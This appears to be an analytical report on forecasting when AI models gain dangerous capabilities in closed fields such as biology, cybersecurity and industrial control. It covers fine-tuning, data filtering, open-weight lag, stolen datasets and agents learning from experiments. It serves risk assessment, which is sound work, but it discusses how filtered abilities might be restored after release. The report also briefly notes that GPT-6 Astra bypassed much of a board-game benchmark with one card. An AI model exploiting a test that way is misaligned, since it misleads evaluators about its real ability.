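OpenAI reports that its internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" level of risk. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this conclusion, though SecureBio's involvement makes the biology results somewhat easier to trust.

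Fine-tuning may add more to the models of late 2026 than it did to gpt-oss. If poor general skills held gpt-oss back in cybersecurity, a model without those weaknesses might gain more from specialist data, because its lack of specialist knowledge would then limit it. Similarly, AISI's simulated plant could test a model's knowledge of controllers only if the model could first get through the office network.

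The study also provides little evidence about rare data. Wallace and colleagues combined public, internal and machine-generated material, and they describe the resulting dataset as small and incomplete because preparing good data requires experts. The team did not have, for example, a large laboratory's private records. The finding is best read as an estimate of what a skilled, well-funded outsider could add in 2025 without such records.

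OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's pretraining data, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without this reduction. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But a model can still learn a fact from the half that remains, so halving the material is very different from removing it. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that further pretraining might have added more than their own method did.

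### Models that never saw the material

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested the effect of removing a subject from the training data as completely as they could. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on all the training text and the others on text from which filters had removed documents that appeared to deal with hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed about one document in twelve. The resulting models scored much lower on the removed subject, and in one form of the test they did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects was not noticeably worse.

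A filtered model is a useful stand-in for a model applied to a closed domain, because its training data was broad but left out one subject. The researchers could also compare it with an otherwise identical model that was trained on the missing material, which nobody can do in a real closed domain.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on text about the missing subject. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, counting repeats. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. This fits the idea that reviving hidden ability takes much less training than adding knowledge. However, 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the amount used in the models' original training, and O'Brien and colleagues note that someone able to do a little fine-tuning could continue for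 longer at small extra cost.

With no further training, the filtered models did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, as did the unfiltered model. The researchers had written these questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them with the passage at hand, so the result shows that the models could find a fact in a text. It is less clear whether they could have used that fact to solve a harder problem.

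The study relied on multiple-choice questions, which can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. Even so, when they trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject, scores often went up. False documents are unlikely to teach correct facts, so the models had perhaps become better at recognising what a likely answer looks like. Forecasters may see scores jump after fine-tuning for the same reason.

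No one appears to have repeated this experiment with larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models over a wide range of sizes, though only up to 1.8 billion parameters, to see how the effect changed. They removed individual tokens of medical text instead of whole documents. For the largest model, the filtering was equivalent to a 7,000-fold loss of computing power for learning medicine, and the loss was smaller for smaller models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that leaving certain sequences out of training weakens biological models on those sequences but not on others, and that larger models tend to lose more.

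Researchers express such losses in computing power because the usual measure of error is hard to interpret. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explains that a poor model needs much less computing power than a good one to reduce its error by the same amount. Using computing power as the measure also allows a rough comparison with the 2023 review. Most of the improvements there that needed little computing power were worth between 5 and a few dozen times the original computing power, far less than the 7,000-fold loss from removing a subject. The tests were too different for the ratio to mean much, but it suggests that general improvements won't easily make up for missing data.

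Capabilities in closed domains may not follow the general trend at a fixed delay. Hernandez and colleagues found that larger models get more out of related data, which might suggest that the gap closes by itself. But Rathi and Radford's result suggests that the gap widens, because a model that has the data benefits even more from its size. If closed domains behave like medicine did when medical data was filtered out of training, models will keep improving at them but fall further behind what they could do with the data, and a forecast that adds a constant delay will predict capabilities too early.

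It is still unclear how long filtering would hold up against fine-tuning in a leading model. *DETER* (November 2026) measures how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one, which is the figure a forecaster would want, but developers of leading models rarely publish anything comparable. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before releasing the weights (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*), but the released model's scores don't show how much of that ability later training would restore.

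### The lag of open-weight models

Outsiders can fine-tune a model freely only once its weights are public, so when they can build on a given level of ability depends largely on how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 self-contained tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from February. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

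In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases this on a comparison of Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index of cybersecurity benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. They caution that some scores come from only a few tests. The two estimates don't show that the lag grew over the summer, because AISI measured the time between releases, whereas Epoch AI counted back from October and so included any time since GLM-5.3 came out.

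Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched a closed model from June on three new cyber ranges, and that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held". The lag is shorter on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

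These figures compare models as released, so someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model might not have to wait that long. Suppose closed models reach some level of ability at time T, open-weight models follow L months later, and a specialist dataset is worth g months of general progress in its field. A person who has the dataset could then reach that level at about

T + L − g

If open-weight models lag closed ones by six months and the dataset is worth 14 months, the fine-tuned open-weight model would arrive eight months before any closed model that lacked the data. If the dataset were worth only two months, the fine-tuned model would arrive four months after the closed one. The 14-month figure is the value of a fivefold gain, taken from the 2023 review, and OpenAI's results suggest a much smaller figure for an outsider without rare data. Nobody has published an estimate of g for an industrial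 or classified field.

The lag may also differ in such fields, and AISI warns against applying its figure outside cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, compared with a May estimate of four months for general ability. That is one unusual test, but it involves physical reasoning that programming benchmarks leave out. Epoch AI also gave models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, and Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. Benchmarks may therefore make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are in practice.

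### Who holds the data

A good reason to worry less about cheap fine-tuning is that in a truly closed field the dataset is scarce, so cheaper training mainly helps people who already have the data. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar argument. They took their fine-tuning text from an existing research collection. The collection and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the collection was meant to be fairly harmless. They expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble, but add that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a dataset relates to what a model gains from it.

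The argument is strongest for tacit knowledge. If nobody has recorded how an expert judges a cell culture by eye, there is no dataset to train on, and cheaper training doesn't help until somebody starts recording. The argument is also fairly strong for facts about a particular site. A stronger model can write training examples for a weaker one, and the 2023 review put the gain from this at about tenfold, but no model can supply a site's valve settings if it was never given them.

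For private documents, the question is mostly who has the files rather than who can train a model. That group can be large, since it includes contractors as well as employees. A good dataset may take experts months to prepare but only minutes to copy, so a single theft could give an outsider the benefit of all that work. Governments hold the classified material, and if models were trained on it, as the Pentagon plans, outside forecasters couldn't see the gain.

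People who have the files may not need to train anything. In Kersting's tests, GPT-5 with access to the vendor's documentation wrote programs that compiled more often than those from the small model after fine-tuning. But using GPT-5 means sending requests and documents to an outside company, which operators of critical sites often forbid. Someone with stolen files would have even more reason to avoid this, so their practical choice is an open-weight model on their own computers, either fine-tuned on the files or able to read them while it works.

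## Can models with tools learn a closed field as they work?

An agent may be able to learn things that no file contains. It reads what it can find, tries something, looks at the result and changes its next attempt. If a machine's manual is missing, an agent may work out part of its contents by sending the machine commands and seeing how it responds. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out that such learning would make dangerous capabilities harder to detect before release, because a model could gain them afterwards.

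How much an agent can learn depends on how well it uses unfamiliar documents, how much it gains from its own attempts, and whether it keeps the results for later tasks. Its weights normally stay fixed, so it has to keep what it learns in its context (the text it can currently draw on) or in notes and programs that it saves.

### Translating from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, has almost no text online. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues gave models a Kalamang grammar of about 500 pages and asked them to translate to and from English. The results suggested that a model could learn a language from a single reference book. But the test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and it didn't show which parts of the book had helped.

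In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split the book into its translated examples and its grammar explanations. They gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their letters and words matched a reference translation.

| Material in the prompt | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
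|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations helped a model that had nothing else, but added little or nothing once it had the examples. Translation into Kalamang was still better with the whole book than with the examples alone. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. A small translation model, fine-tuned on the book's examples for an hour on one graphics processor, scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book.

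In a closed domain, old job records and finished projects might therefore teach a model more than a textbook would, but this depends on the task. When Gemini had to tell a genuine Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one, it did better with a summary of the grammar than with examples alone. GPT-5 also gained a lot from Mitsubishi's documentation, perhaps because it already knew similar programming languages and needed to learn only the differences.

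### New manuals, laws and data

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of newer models. Experts wrote 500 sets of material that models could not have seen in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the 1,899 tasks, and the ten models averaged 17.2%. Without the material, a model solved less than 1%.

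Strict marking makes these results look worse than they are, as it does with the Virology Capabilities Test. An answer has to meet all of its criteria, about 17 on average, so a model with a 23.7% success rate could have met about 92% of the individual criteria. But the strict score may be more useful for practical work. For example, in one task Gemini 3 Pro correctly rejected a drone command that wasn't in the manual, then left the required airspace request out of its flight plan.

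Scores also fell as the material got longer. Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than 20 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. The full records of an industrial site would be far longer than the average input, which was about 10,000 tokens. Models did worst at working out rules from data or simulations, where they averaged 11.8%. Among these tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of those based on experimental data but only 16.8% of those based on observations.

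A forecaster could not have extended a trend here, because GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points lower than GPT-5.1. Results from later in 2026 are sparse. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page lists a June score of 20.5% for the open-weight model MiniMax M3. In July, *CLBench-V*, which adds charts and images, reported a best overall score of 0.28 across six models. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods on the original test and found limited gains over putting all the material in the prompt. None of these figures covers the leading models of late 2026, which have improved quickly at learning by trial and error.

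### Learning by trial and error

Epoch AI uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game played mostly with cards, to measure whether models learn as they work. A model plays ten games and keeps notes, and its score is the better of its last two games. In July 2026 Epoch AI found that models barely improved with practice. They kept choosing similar decks when they should have tried different ones. Even a guide written by an experienced player raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of a possible 21.

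That finding was out of date within about three months. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, by October Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting with ten games than with two. Other leading models gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra now scores above the median human player. It had also found a way to bypass much of the game with one card, as had the best human player, and Epoch AI banned the card.

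A model's score can depend heavily on how it stores what it has learned. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which models have to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. At its highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 98.6% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. With that software, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But in these games, the same action in the same position always has the same effect, which isn't true of a cell culture.

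*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, covers tasks closer to real work. Its 134 tasks include software engineering, analysis of scientific data and professional documents, and agents have at least 12 hours for each. They can test their work locally and submit it to a hidden grader for feedback. To check that agents were learning rather than getting lucky, the paper compared one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate runs 36.1, so keeping its experience raised the model's score by about seven points.

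Averaged over all the tasks, scores followed a simple curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent on the task, S_max is the maximum score the agent approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway to that score, and β sets the steepness of the curve. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining 5.5 hours to within one point on average. Scores on a single task were much less regular, with long flat stretches and sudden jumps. A forecaster interested in one closed domain may therefore have only an irregular curve to extrapolate. If the environment never provides some necessary fact, S_max will be low however long the agent works.

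Newer models learn faster. On 18 tasks where models began with similar scores, *EdgeBench* found that the gain in score over two hours doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. But all the tasks ran on computers, and *EdgeBench* left out tasks that depended mainly on vision.

### GPT-5 in two laboratories

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an attempt to improve a standard, harmless procedure for copying DNA in bacteria. GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations at a time. Scientists at the start-up Red Queen Bio tested them and uploaded the results, and the model planned its next batch from the best ones. The scientists answered clarifying questions but gave no other guidance.

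The final procedure produced 79 times as many verified copies as the original from the same amount of DNA. One part of the procedure improved 2.6-fold over five rounds and 44 reactions. The other part improved 36-fold after a single round of 13 suggestions, which GPT-5 made before seeing any results for it. Most of the gain therefore came without repeated learning, so the study is better evidence that the model had good ideas than that it learned much from experiments. OpenAI adds that the improvements are specific to this set-up and that the new method for the first part is unlikely to replace the simpler standard one in most uses.

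A robot also carried out one of the improved versions. Its relative gain was close to the scientists' (2.13-fold against 2.39-fold), but it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. The lower yield may not matter much for comparing recipes, but it would matter to someone who needed a usable amount of product.

OpenAI's second study, *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), used far more automation. GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, with the aim of making a common test protein more cheaply outside living cells. Software rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. Over six rounds, the laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions. According to SynBioBeta, the cost fell 40%, from the previous best of $698 per gram to $422. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost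 and titer* reports that the yield rose by 27%.

Reading seems to have helped as well as experiment. GPT-5 set the record in the three rounds after it received a computer, a web browser and relevant papers, and many of its designs beat the previous best immediately. But it also had data from the earlier rounds, so the study can't separate the effect of reading from that of experiment. People still had to handle the chemicals and improve the laboratory's procedures, and the result covers only one protein and one production system.

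### What makes learning fast or slow

The Ginkgo laboratory ran about 800 times as many reactions as the scientists did in the five rounds of the first study, but GPT-5 had only one more round to learn from. The whole project took six months, according to R&D World, and the last three rounds took two months, or about three weeks each. Robots greatly increased the number of reactions per round, but GPT-5 couldn't use the results of one reaction to improve others in the same batch.

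An agent can revise its work far more often on a computer. In one 12-hour *EdgeBench* run, GPT-5.5 submitted 224 versions of an analysis of gravitational waves, about one every three minutes. Only 27 noticeably improved its best score. Each cycle in OpenAI's first study took one or two days, so 224 attempts in sequence would take seven to fifteen months at that pace. Running them in batches of nine would cut that to between 25 and 50 days, if the agent could learn as much from 25 rounds as from 224 separate results.

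Feedback also has to be reliable. If results vary randomly by about σ and the true improvement is d, the number of repeats needed to detect it is roughly proportional to (σ/d)². An improvement half as large takes four times as many repeats. In OpenAI's first study, the scientists measured each variation only once. When they retested the eight best, many showed smaller gains, so the model had been learning partly from lucky results.

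An agent also has to be able to afford its failures, and simulators, laboratories and working plants differ greatly in this:

| | Simulator | Laboratory bench | Running plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a result | Often seconds or minutes | Often days or weeks | Seconds for a sensor reading, longer for a slow process |
| Attempts at once | As many as the computers allow | A few by hand, thousands with robots | Usually one |
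| Reliability | Repeatable, but may not match the real site | Random variation, so repeats are needed | Real, but other changes at the site can confuse the result |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Very low | Materials and staff time | Possible damage, injury or loss of service |

An industrial plant can give faster feedback than a laboratory but still be a worse place to learn, because one bad attempt may rule out another. An agent could practise on a simulator first, but building an accurate one requires much of the site information that the agent lacks.

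### The budget behind a forecast

Each attempt also uses tokens, so a token limit can hide much of what an agent could do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the institute's simulated office network with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also found that Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit.

The token budget can change a forecast by more than a year. For the leading models in AISI's study, the time horizon on cyberattack tasks was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. That sevenfold difference is about 2.8 doublings, or 13 months at AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, which on a logarithmic scale would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

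A larger token budget can be cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, and about 8% of the tasks became solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A forecast that a model will be able to break into a network should therefore state how much the user is willing to spend.

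Extra tokens help less when an agent can't check its work. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a plateau may instead reflect a time limit or a cap on the number of steps. In a laboratory, the number of experiments is such a cap, so forecasts for laboratory work need to state how many rounds of experiments they assume as well as how many tokens.

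### Can tools make up for missing data?

If an agent can find out what it needs by acting, it may matter little that nobody has published the information. In Booz Allen's mock factory, models worked out what much of the equipment did without engineering documents. Models have quickly become better at learning from attempts, as the board game shows. Agents can also reuse what another agent has learned, as weaker models did with Opus's helper programs, whereas each new human apprentice has to practise.

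The opposing case is that better models can't make cells grow faster. Suppose a project needs R rounds, and each takes m hours of planning by the model and l hours in the laboratory. The total is

T = R × (m + l)

If planning takes one hour and the laboratory work takes 36, a model that planned instantly would save less than 3% of the time. Robots let a laboratory test more ideas per round, but they may not make each round shorter. Someone without robots still needs the manual skill that most novices lacked in the Active Site trial.

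But a better model can reduce R by choosing more informative experiments or starting with better ideas. If it needs five rounds instead of ten, the project takes half as long, even if each round takes the same time. Models can sometimes make large gains before any feedback arrives, as GPT-5 did with a 36-fold gain from one round of suggestions. Slow feedback therefore seems more likely to delay progress in laboratory biology than to prevent it, and the delay may shrink as models improve.

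Scarce public training data should remain a barrier longest where an agent can't look up the missing facts or safely test its guesses, as with precise control of an unfamiliar chemical plant and probably some classified work. The barrier should be weakest for equipment that someone can buy and experiment on in private, since a failed attempt then costs only money.

No published study seems to have measured how quickly R is falling in laboratory work. OpenAI could measure this by giving its newer models the same DNA-copying task and counting how many rounds each needs to match GPT-5's result. The test would have to keep GPT-5's published solution from the newer models, though they may already have seen it in training.
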